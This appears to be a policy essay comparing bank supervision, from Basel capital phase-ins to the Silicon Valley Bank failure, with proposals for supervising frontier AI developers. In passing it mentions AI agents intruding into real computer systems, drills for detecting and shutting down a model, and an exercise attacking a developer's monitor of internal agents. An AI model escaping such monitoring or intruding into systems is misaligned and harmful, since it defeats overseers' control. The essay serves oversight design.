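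The EU's extra time for older models has little lasting effect. A model released in July 2025 will be two years old when the duties begin to apply to it, and its developer may well have withdrawn it by then. But the extra time gives developers some reason to release a model just before a deadline. A future law could remove that incentive by covering every model still on sale, or in use inside the company, when the duties begin.

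### Eighteen months at the 2026 pace

Suppose Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027. With an 18-month wait, the requirements would begin on 1 January 2029.

OpenAI's main models give an idea of what could happen in between. GPT-5.6 appeared in June 2026, GPT-6 Astra was in use by September, and GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of November. That is roughly one new model every two and a half months:

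18 months ÷ 2.5 months per model = about 7 models

Three models are a small sample to forecast from, and releases could slow down. But a developer that released half as often would still release three or four models before the rules applied. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about 40 models in the eight years between the Basel III agreement and its last step.

The count also includes unreleased models, because the SAFE draft covers models that a company uses internally. Anthropic's three unreleased models of August to November 2026 came about a month and a half apart. At that pace, there would be 12 in 18 months.

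A bank also makes new loans during a phase-in, but a mortgage from the last year is much the same product as one from the first. The seventh AI model, however, could have abilities that nobody had in mind when Congress passed the law. Its developer might also have used the first six to build it.

The bank schedules also phased in protection, whereas an 18-month wait with no intermediate steps provides none until the last day. In January 2013, at the first step of Basel III, banks already had to have common equity of 3.5%, half of the eventual 7%.

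### Protection during the wait

Congress could give an agency emergency powers from the day the law is signed, so that the agency could stop a model while still writing the detailed rules. In the example, each of the seven models would be released as usual unless something went wrong with it.

The weakness is that the agency would have little evidence at first, because it would start with no approved tests and few examiners. To survive in court, its early orders would have to rest on facts that are easy to prove, such as a developer's refusal to be tested or an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. Such orders would not cover a model that could help someone make a virus but had not yet done so.

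The Basel I rule against letting capital fall suggests a useful addition. During the wait, a developer could be free to strengthen its published safety framework but need the agency's permission to weaken it. The agency would only have to decide whether a change weakened the framework, which is usually easier than judging how good the framework is. This requirement would mainly burden developers that had promised too much and had a good reason to change the promise. It would also be a little unfair, since a company with a vague framework would have less to live up to.

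A developer could instead take on the full duties as soon as one of its models passed a capability threshold, or on the final date if none had. Bank regulation has a similar trigger in the counter-cyclical buffer, which authorities switch on when lending grows too fast. Under the 2010 agreement, countries with excessive credit growth were also supposed to consider phasing in the other new buffer faster.

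The threshold is hard to set. If it were set at the level of the best model on the day of enactment, nearly all of the seven later models would exceed it, so there would be almost no phase-in, and auditors and examiners would not be ready. A much higher threshold would require someone to judge in advance which abilities were dangerous. Outside testers would also have to do the measuring, so this remedy needs at least a small testing body at the start. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already exists and could begin with the two or three abilities that matter most.

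A third approach is to test a rule before making it compulsory. The leverage ratio started this way. Supervisors began monitoring it in 2011, a trial period ran from 2013, banks had to publish their figures from 2015, and the Committee planned to make the ratio a binding minimum in 2018. The Committee could adjust the minimum based on the results, but banks knew from the beginning when the trial was supposed to end.

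A trial for AI would let outsiders test all seven models without blocking any of them. A trial is most useful for new measurements, such as Mehta's scores for autonomy and reach, which nobody has tried on real models. The White House is asking developers to hire outside auditors but has set no date after which they must, so a company that finds the audits inconvenient can wait for official interest to fade.

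The German banks' risk estimates were lower when their capital requirements depended on them. A developer might likewise report its test results more candidly before they have consequences, which is another reason to run trials early. The regulator could keep the trial results, compare them with later ones from similar models, and ask the developer to explain any sudden improvement once the results began to count.

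A trial costs little and can start immediately, but it doesn't give the government power to act on a bad result. Emergency powers would, and they would be easier to defend in court if the trial had produced evidence. Capability triggers offer the strongest protection of the three but need the most preparation, so they are probably the last that a new agency could use well.

A statute should also specify who can change the dates. The European Commission had the power to postpone the trading-risk rules by up to two years, and it postponed them by the full two. The Basel III agreement, by contrast, let national authorities shorten the transition where appropriate. An AI law could let the regulator bring a deadline forward but require a vote of the legislature to push it back. Legislators could still postpone their own law, as the EU's did in July 2026, but they would have to do it in public.

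## Supervising developers and enforcing the rules

Bank supervisors mostly check and enforce compliance without fining anyone. They read a bank's internal papers, tell its managers in private what to fix, and restrict the bank's business if the problems aren't fixed. The AI laws in force so far rely much more on published documents and fines.

### How supervisors put pressure on a bank

Examiners work inside the biggest American banks all year. They meet managers, read internal risk reports, and sometimes study one subject in depth, such as how the bank would raise cash in an emergency. The Federal Reserve also runs some examinations at several banks at once to compare them.

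When examiners find a weakness, they send the bank a letter that it may not publish, describing a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the weakness is serious. Examiners also rate each bank, and a poor rating can stop it from buying other companies. If the weakness remains, the supervisor can have the bank sign a private agreement, then issue a public order backed by fines.

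A supervisor can also raise an individual bank's capital requirement. The European Central Bank sets a separate add-on for each large bank it supervises. For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, an add-on of two percentage points means another €2 billion of capital, so the bank's owners bear the cost of weak controls until the bank fixes them.

Some restrictions apply without anyone having to decide on them. Under Basel III, a bank needs common equity of 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets plus a buffer of 2.5%. It may use up the buffer, but it must then keep a growing share of its profits:

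| Common equity ratio | Share of profits the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | None |
| 6.375–7% | 40% |
| 5.75–6.375% | 60% |
| 5.125–5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5–5.125% | 100% |

A bank with a ratio of 6% and profits of €1 billion could pay out at most €400 million in dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. American law adds harsher steps. A bank whose total capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets must submit a recovery plan and limit its growth. Regulators must normally take over a bank within 90 days of its equity falling to 2% of its assets. Congress introduced this system in 1991, after supervisors had let failing savings banks stay open through the 1980s while their losses grew.

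The Federal Reserve also tests the largest banks against a hypothetical recession, usually every year. If a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12% to 8% in that recession, the bank needs a buffer of at least four percentage points instead of the usual 2.5. As a last resort, supervisors can take away a bank's licence, as the German supervisor did with Herstatt.

### Wells Fargo's growth limit

To meet sales targets, Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million, about three days of that year's profit. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve capped the bank's total assets. The Fed announced the same day that the bank would replace four directors within the year, according to a press release cited by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats.

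Under the Federal Reserve's asset cap, Wells Fargo could keep serving its customers but could not grow while its competitors did, so each year of delay cost it more. The bank had to show that it had improved, and an outside reviewer had to examine those improvements before the cap could be lifted, according to the Federal Reserve's *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025). Meeting these conditions took more than seven years. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called the punishment unprecedented and reported that the bank's shares surged when it ended. The Federal Reserve (2026) closed the rest of the case the following March, after a second outside review.

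The cap held the attention of the bank's managers, which a fine of three days' profit had not done. But Wells Fargo took so long to satisfy the Federal Reserve that a developer working at OpenAI's 2026 pace would release about 35 models in the same time. A growth limit on a developer would have to cover new models as well as the number of customers, because new models could make the company much more dangerous even if it didn't grow.

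### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of how it had supervised the bank. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reported that the bank had 31 open findings on the day it closed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had marked 12 of the 31 for immediate attention.

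| Date | What supervisors knew or did |
|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Three yearly examinations note weaknesses in managing interest-rate risk, without a formal finding |
| February 2021 | The bank passes $100 billion in assets and moves to the large-bank supervision programme |
| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on liquidity |
| August 2022 | They rate the bank's governance deficient |
| November 2022 | They issue the first finding on interest-rate risk |
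| 1 December 2022 | A staff memo warns that clients have withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank closes, with an agreement on repairs still in draft |

The memo identified the danger fairly well. It named liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession and warned that selling bonds to pay depositors could cause heavy losses. Three months later the bank sold bonds, and the run began the next day.

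The Federal Reserve gives several reasons why supervisors did not act on what they knew. The supervisory regime changed abruptly at $100 billion in assets, and senior officials did not want examiners to apply the stricter rules early. A new team then had to get to know the bank. In autumn 2021 that team considered rating its governance deficient, but the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months before, and officials thought there was not yet enough evidence to overturn that. They waited for another examination, which delayed the rating until August 2022.

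Officials had also been telling examiners for several years to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required this, but staff felt the change. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect an agreement about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. The later draft agreement needed approval from several offices in two agencies, some of which wanted to wait for more examinations.

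A shortage of supervisors made matters worse. Between 2016 and 2022 the banking industry's assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. The new team was authorised to have 20 people but had only 15 at the end of 2022.

Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues instead that examiners were "plenty assertive", but about processes and paperwork rather than the risks that sank the bank. The list of findings partly supports this. Thirteen of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. But six concerned liquidity, and those had been open for 16 months. The examiners spent a lot of effort on lesser problems and were also too slow with the serious ones they had found.

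The Federal Reserve's inspector general had already reached much the same conclusion in 2011 about banks that failed after the financial crisis.

The Federal Reserve found that when the bank's internal tests showed too much risk, the bank changed the assumptions behind them. An AI developer would be doing the same thing if it rewrote a threshold in its safety framework after a worrying test, and an examiner inside the company might see it happen.

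### The same tools for AI developers

| Bank tool | A version for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Resident examiners | Technical staff from a public agency who can see training runs, logs and test results |
| Confidential findings | Private letters with a deadline for each repair |
| Extra capital for one bank | Extra safeguards for one developer, such as human approval before its agents use the internet |
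| Automatic restrictions | No new models or users while a serious finding is overdue |
| Stress test | An unannounced drill in detecting and stopping a model |
| Growth limit | A cap on training compute or users until outsiders confirm the repairs |
| Loss of licence | An order to withdraw a model |

Automatic restrictions are the most direct answer to the delays at Silicon Valley Bank. One such rule would make a bank stop growing whenever a finding marked for immediate attention stayed open for a year. Silicon Valley Bank had a finding of this kind from June 2020, so it would have had to stop growing in June 2021, before it reached its peak size. That finding was about fixing known software weaknesses and had nothing to do with deposits or bonds, so the rule would have worked almost by accident.

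The 1991 system did nothing for Silicon Valley Bank because its trigger is reported capital, which left out most of the losses on the bank's bonds. An AI law has no capital ratio to use, and a trigger based on a developer's own risk score would encourage the developer to lower the score. A fact that is hard to dispute, such as an overdue repair, would be a safer trigger. A developer could still claim that it had made the repair, so an outsider would have to confirm it, as at Wells Fargo.

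Bank stress tests can be adapted surprisingly well to AI. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, argued in the *Financial Times* for bank-style supervision of AI. Under his proposal, examiners would write an emergency scenario, such as an AI system taking control of a power grid or a payment network, and the company would have to show that its staff could override the system or shut it down. The company would not see the scenario beforehand. Hughes says that the Federal Reserve also keeps its scenarios secret. In October 2025, however, the Fed proposed to consult the public on each year's scenario in advance.

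A simpler drill would test the company's own monitoring. Examiners could run a harmless agent that behaved like the intruders in the Hugging Face incident and measure how many hours staff took to notice it and how many more they took to stop it. Those two numbers would be easier to compare between companies than each developer's description of a risk as "moderate". In October 2026 METR, the testing organisation, reported a similar exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

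Keeping supervisory findings confidential is harder to defend. Secrecy lets a bank admit a problem without starting a run, and a developer has a similar interest in hiding a security hole until the hole is fixed. But secrecy also meant that nobody outside the bank and its supervisors could ask why Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings. An AI supervisor could keep the details private and publish how many serious findings each developer has and how long they have been open.

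Withdrawing a bank's licence is simpler than withdrawing an AI developer's, because a state can move the deposits to another bank over a weekend. Businesses that have built their software on one model cannot switch to another so quickly. A regulator might therefore order a developer to withdraw a new model but let it keep an older, safer one running.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that every frontier AI developer give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent and wrote that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic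 co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

Anthropic committed itself at once and promised that evaluators could publish without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Business Today's *AI safety warning* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. But a month later, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets.

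The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October is more generous than that. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, which reviews biological risk, needs approval to publish.

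Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that evaluators are not allowed access to the architecture, partly because they may also work for competitors. For the same reason, the six evaluators work separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, its host. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI doing AI research. It thought, among other criticisms, that a staff survey on how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR was reviewing a finished document, whereas evaluators working on site might learn of a weak survey while there was still time to run a better one.

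A bank examiner can order a bank to fix problems but cannot disclose them publicly, whereas METR can publish its findings about Anthropic but cannot make the company act on them. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes to address this by making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a federal law. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the voluntary White House accord also calls for oversight by company boards.

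Six people may be too few. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that whatever they missed would go unreviewed. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot. Silicon Valley Bank had 15 examiners, who could not keep up even with decades of established practice to draw on.

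### Who the examiners would be

Money is not the main obstacle. Teams of 20 at each of five developers would total 100 people. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $50 million a year, or $10 million per developer. Anthropic earned $10 million about every 78 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A levy on developers would have a precedent, since national banks already pay the fees that fund the Comptroller of the Currency. It would also spare the agency from having to ask Congress to fund salaries that look excessive compared with those of other officials.

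The harder problem is finding qualified people outside the developers. According to an article in Fortune (2026), the FRONTIER Act would create a market for outside verification, which would draw engineers and auditors into a new profession. Training them would take years, so until then an agency would have to recruit from the developers. It would need to make recruits sell their shares first, since an examiner with $5 million of a developer's stock could lose a lot of money by writing an honest report.

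Examiners can also become too sympathetic to the people they see every day. A 2009 report for the New York Fed by the finance professor David Beim described examiners who deferred to banks and were afraid to speak up. Banking agencies therefore rotate examiners. The Comptroller of the Currency limits its lead examiner to five years at one bank, and Hughes suggests three for AI because the technology changes so fast. Frequent rotation can slow supervision, because a new examiner needs months to learn how a company works. The handover at Silicon Valley Bank was one cause of delay.

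American law also bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the government. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so if a similar ban covered just the company an examiner had supervised, the examiner could still join its closest rival. A useful ban would have to cover all of them, and few specialists would then become examiners unless the job paid well.

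Hughes objects most strongly to letting developers hire their own evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act would. He compares this to credit rating before 2008, when issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities. Anthropic has itself proposed a partial remedy. Under its June 2026 framework, described by The Decoder, evaluators would be rated and assigned to developers, so that a company could not pick the most lenient one. This would remove much of the conflict of interest even if developers still paid the evaluators, but a public agency would still be needed to act on the findings of private evaluators.

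### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator with access to a developer's offices and systems still depends on employees to explain what the documents mean. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out, AP reported.

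The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the way the company announced the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. A company needs to stop staff from sharing model weights, customer data or security details, even with a trusted evaluator. But if employees cannot tell in advance what they may say, careful ones will say very little, and the evaluator will not know what it has missed.

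Bank employees' position is clearer because federal law protects them from retaliation when they give a regulator information about possible violations. California's SB 53 protects staff who report dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not list private evaluators, so it probably does not cover a conversation with METR. A law that gives evaluators a role could also protect what employees tell them and list the few kinds of information that employees need permission to share. On 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. These would help only if managers could not later find out who said what.

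The EU has set up its own secure inbox, where engineers, contractors and other insiders can report AI Act violations anonymously to the AI Office and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anonymity protects people well in a large company, but in a team of five a manager may guess who sent the report.

### Fines and reporting deadlines

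Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $128,000 a minute. Measured against that, the maximum penalties look like this:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time Anthropic needs to earn it | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
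| New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 | 72 hours |
| EU | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |

The €15 million minimum only matters for a company with turnover below €500 million. Above that, 3% of turnover is larger and grows with the company, while the American maximums stay the same regardless of the developer's wealth.

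A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue, and further safety tests would delay its release by a week. The delay would cost about $130 million in sales. A $1 million fine would not deter the company, even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's current revenue, but with a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $100 million, which is still less than the sales lost by waiting.

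Daily fines would help a little. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Senate bill introduced by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner on 24 September would create an AI Safety Board with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a whole year would cost $91 million, or half a day of Anthropic's revenue. Small fines still have some use because companies also care about lawsuits and their reputation. But for the largest developers, an order that stops a release is a much stronger threat than any of these fines. A technology executive quoted by Help Net Security expects that in Europe, too, orders to stop using a system until it complies will hurt more than fines.

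Reporting deadlines matter because a supervisor cannot warn other companies about an attack it has not heard of. American banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that it has happened. New York's 72-hour deadline is close to that. California's 15 days is long for an intrusion that might still be going on, and in that time an agent that has got past one developer's controls could get past another's in the same way. Quick reports will often be incomplete or wrong, so a law could require a few facts immediately and the full account later.

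### Powers that governments have used

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, demand documents from them, test the models itself and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled.

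The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The other covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model.

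In October the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent the security requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's intrusions because it thought the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. One likely difficulty is that OpenAI's main prototype was not on the market.

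The public record so far contains questions but no fine or restriction on a model. The AI Office had said beforehand that it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that campaigners urged the office to use its powers early, and that one of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, predicted that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. The Commission also has to consider how the US government might react. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

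The Commission is building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This may be its most useful step, though a less visible one, because an agency that can produce its own evidence has less reason to delay. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners delayed because they thought they needed more evidence.

The United States has acted faster and explained itself less. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the export controls of June 2026 began late on a Friday, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not tell which users were foreign.

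The worry had some basis, because banks had warned the Treasury that advanced models could expose critical systems to attack, including the Federal Reserve's payment network, which moved more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of the year. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* on 26 June that Anthropic was still negotiating to bring the models back. The administration lifted the controls days later.

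An export order can stop a model within hours, which no AI law in force in the United States can do. But Congress wrote export controls to keep goods and technology from foreigners, and they do not address a model that is dangerous in the hands of an American or while its developer tests it. The order also did not name a test that the models had failed, so other developers could not use it to learn what to fix.

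Bank law has a better emergency power. When a bank's conduct threatens serious harm, its regulator can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately. The regulator must serve formal charges with the order, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to suspend it. An AI supervisor with the same power could stop a model immediately, and would have to defend its reasons before a judge soon afterwards if the developer challenged the order.

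## Keeping national rules aligned across countries

An American supervisor can order an American developer to withdraw a model, but it has no such power over a Chinese developer whose model anyone in America can download. Bank regulators faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when a country that tightened its rules alone put its own banks at a disadvantage. They responded with a common standard, which more than 100 countries adopted although none had a legal duty to. Researchers disagree about why, and only some of their explanations would apply to AI.

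### Why countries adopted the 1988 standard

*Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) gives an example of the disadvantage. Two banks each have assets of $100, but one has $5 of capital and the other has $2.50. If both banks' shareholders want a return of 50%, the first bank must earn $2.50 and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less. Governments that wanted competitive banks therefore often loosened their rules.

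American politicians faced this problem after the Latin American debt crisis. Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* reports that the nine largest US banks had lent the equivalent of 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which could not repay. Congress agreed to put $8.4 billion into the International Monetary Fund, whose loans would help the debtor countries keep paying the banks, but it wanted the banks to hold more capital in return. The banks objected that they were already struggling against Japanese competitors. Congress then linked stricter US rules to an international agreement.

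According to the UK Parliament's *International banking supervision*, the American supervisors and the Bank of England announced a joint proposal on 8 January 1987 and were also discussing it with supervisors in Japan and Europe. By December the central bankers of the Group of Ten had agreed on a common version. Kapstein attributes the agreement to market changes that had made national rules ineffective, a growing shared understanding of the risks, and American and British leadership.

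Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, deny that the agreement benefited everyone. They argue that American policymakers sought to solve a political problem at home by shifting income from Japanese banks to American ones. In their account, the other countries agreed only after the United States had used its financial power to make it impossible to keep the old rules. The largest foreign banks kept more assets in the United States and Britain than anywhere else abroad. According to accounts cited by Simmons (2001) in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, Japan, Germany and France accepted the plan partly because they feared that their banks would fall short of the standards in those two countries.

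Quillin disputes that Japan lost. Japanese officials had considerable influence on the final text, and investors at the time saw the agreement as a victory for Japanese banks. Oatley and Nabors could still be right about what the Americans intended, since a government can try to hurt foreign competitors and fail.

By 1994, 92% of the 129 countries in one survey said they used a risk-weighted approach like Basel's. Pressure on Japan does not explain why so many other countries adopted it, and Simmons thinks market pressure did far more than political pressure. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a bank is sound, so a bank from a country with weak rules looks like a risky partner. The governor of Australia's central bank said that banks in countries that did not adopt the approach risked looking like "somewhat inferior institutions".

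More generally, Simmons argues that the spread of a rule from a dominant financial centre depends on whether other countries gain by copying it, and on whether their refusal would harm the dominant centre:

| | Others gain by copying | Others gain by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal harms the dominant centre | Bank capital: markets spread the rule, with technical help from an international body | Money laundering: the rule spreads only under political pressure |
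| Refusal does little harm | Company accounts: the rule spreads with little official effort | Countries keep different rules |

Some countries stood to lose money by copying American rules against money laundering. Banking secrecy was profitable for countries such as Switzerland and Liechtenstein, and stricter American rules made it more so. In 1989 rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews its members' laws, can expel them, and publishes a list of uncooperative countries that banks should avoid. Turkey changed its law after the task force sanctioned it, but progress elsewhere was slow and incomplete when Simmons wrote.

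A country can also copy a rule that does not suit it. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) looks at eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It finds regulators in poorer countries adopting even the most complex Basel standards, although their banks are mostly small and domestic.

### How countries grade one another's bank rules

A government that adopts a standard for its reputation may quietly weaken it. Suppose a bank has €8 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the Basel rules. If the government lets the bank exclude €10 billion of those assets, its reported capital ratio rises from 8% to 8.9% without any new capital.

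In 2012 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision began publishing reviews to identify such differences. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014), which covers the EU, sets out the method. A Canadian supervisor led six experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. They compared EU law with 14 parts of the Basel framework and graded the EU on each part and overall, using the same scale.

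The grades depend on how much a difference changes banks' capital ratios, or could change them later. The team estimated this for a sample of 20 banks. The EU had to show that a difference did not matter, and it generally got no credit for rules stricter than Basel's. The United States received its own review on the same day, and Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014) compares the two:

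| Grade | Parts of EU rules | Parts of US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 0 | 1 |
| **Overall** | **Materially non-compliant** | **Largely compliant** |

The EU received its worst grade for its rules on derivatives. Basel III requires capital against the risk that the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy, but EU law exempted many contracts with public bodies and non-financial companies. The EU also let banks that normally used their own risk models permanently exclude some loans from them, including loans to governments, which could then get a risk weight of zero. Bruegel attributes both choices to legislators who wanted banks to lend more to governments and companies.

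The Committee could not impose a penalty. The EU authorities praised the reviewers' work but said it would be hard to justify changing the derivatives law while the Committee was revising its own rule. Leaders in the European Parliament were angrier, saying the Committee worked "without legitimacy and without any transparency". The reviewers had also criticised a discount for loans to small companies, which the EU extended in 2019. The rules the EU began applying in January 2025 still include the derivatives exemption.

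The review had some effect before publication, because the EU fixed several of the problems the team had first identified. Bruegel also argued that a country that departs from the standard loses influence over the next one and gives others an excuse to depart too. Authorities delayed the 2017 package, each pointing to another, which suggests that Bruegel was right about the excuse.

The reviewers compare written rules and do not check how well a country enforces them. China, Singapore, Switzerland and Brazil all received the top grade in 2013, but the grade did not measure how strict their supervisors were. A review of AI laws would need to cover enforcement too. For example, visiting experts could repeat one of a developer's tests and compare the result with the one the national supervisor had accepted.

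### Whether the same pressures exist for AI

A researcher funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy spent about six weeks studying the Basel Accords as a possible model for AI and biosecurity standards. The researcher concluded that consensus among officials was central to the system and took many years to build. Members could reach it because they agreed on what a banking crisis was and wanted to avoid one. Earlier bank failures had spurred them to act, and American concern about Japanese competition added pressure.

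The researcher did not favour an early attempt at a Basel-style standard for AI, because there was too little agreement about the problem. Such an attempt would probably do worse than Basel unless several smaller accidents served as warnings first. Consensus would also do little to stop people who wanted to cause harm. The researcher still saw value in voluntary standards, mainly because they would train people and build institutions that later standards would need.

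The accidents have since happened. The leaders who signed the call of 21 September 2026 cited AI systems that had broken into real computers, and the incidents prompted new bills in Congress. But there is still no agreement about the danger, especially between the governments that matter most.

Rules in two countries could cover most of the frontier, because most of the leading developers are American and the best models with published weights are Chinese. The first Basel standard, by contrast, needed the agreement of the whole Group of Ten. But in 1987 the United States and Britain were allies that wanted much the same rule, whereas the United States and China are rivals, and each has reason to fear that the other would use a safety rule to gain an advantage.

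By Simmons's test, AI safety seems closer to money laundering than to bank capital. A hospital or bank may well prefer a model that outsiders have tested for reliability, so market pressure could spread some testing rules. But few customers would pay more for a model because it is less likely to help a stranger make a virus. A country with lax rules would let its developers release models sooner, while the resulting harm could occur in any country. Aligning national rules on catastrophic risk would therefore probably depend mostly on political pressure.

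Control over market access gives regulators less leverage over foreign AI developers than it gave them over Japanese banks. Japanese banks in the 1980s needed offices in New York and London, so American and British regulators could set conditions for operating there. But if a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, people in the United States can run the model even if the developer has no office there. American regulators could forbid cloud companies to offer the model, which would stop most businesses from using it, but a criminal could still run a copy on private hardware.

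The EU has more leverage over companies that want to sell to Europeans, and its AI Act already applies to American developers that do. The United States dominates AI, as it did finance, but it has no federal safety standard for other countries to copy. Until Congress passes one of the bills now before it, American negotiators can offer little more than the rules of a few states.

### The agreements of 2026

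Governments made several international declarations and agreements in the autumn of 2026, but none included all the countries and companies that matter most:

| Agreement | Who joined | Who stayed out | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission | United States, China, Britain and France | Mandatory testing, common standards and a possible UN-backed body |
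| Washington summit, September | United States and China | Everyone else | A channel for reporting AI incidents, and talks in November |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | United States and China | Everyone else | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI |
| Paris call, November | Six countries and ten companies | United States, China, Google and Meta | Some independent testing, early warnings and shutdowns |

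Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched the September call. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross defined capability thresholds. The call does not define those thresholds or create the institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The UN secretary-general welcomed the idea.

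France signed the Paris call, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Most of the states that signed have no frontier developer to regulate, though France is an exception because Mistral is based there. Mistral, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that joined, and they agreed to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce these commitments.

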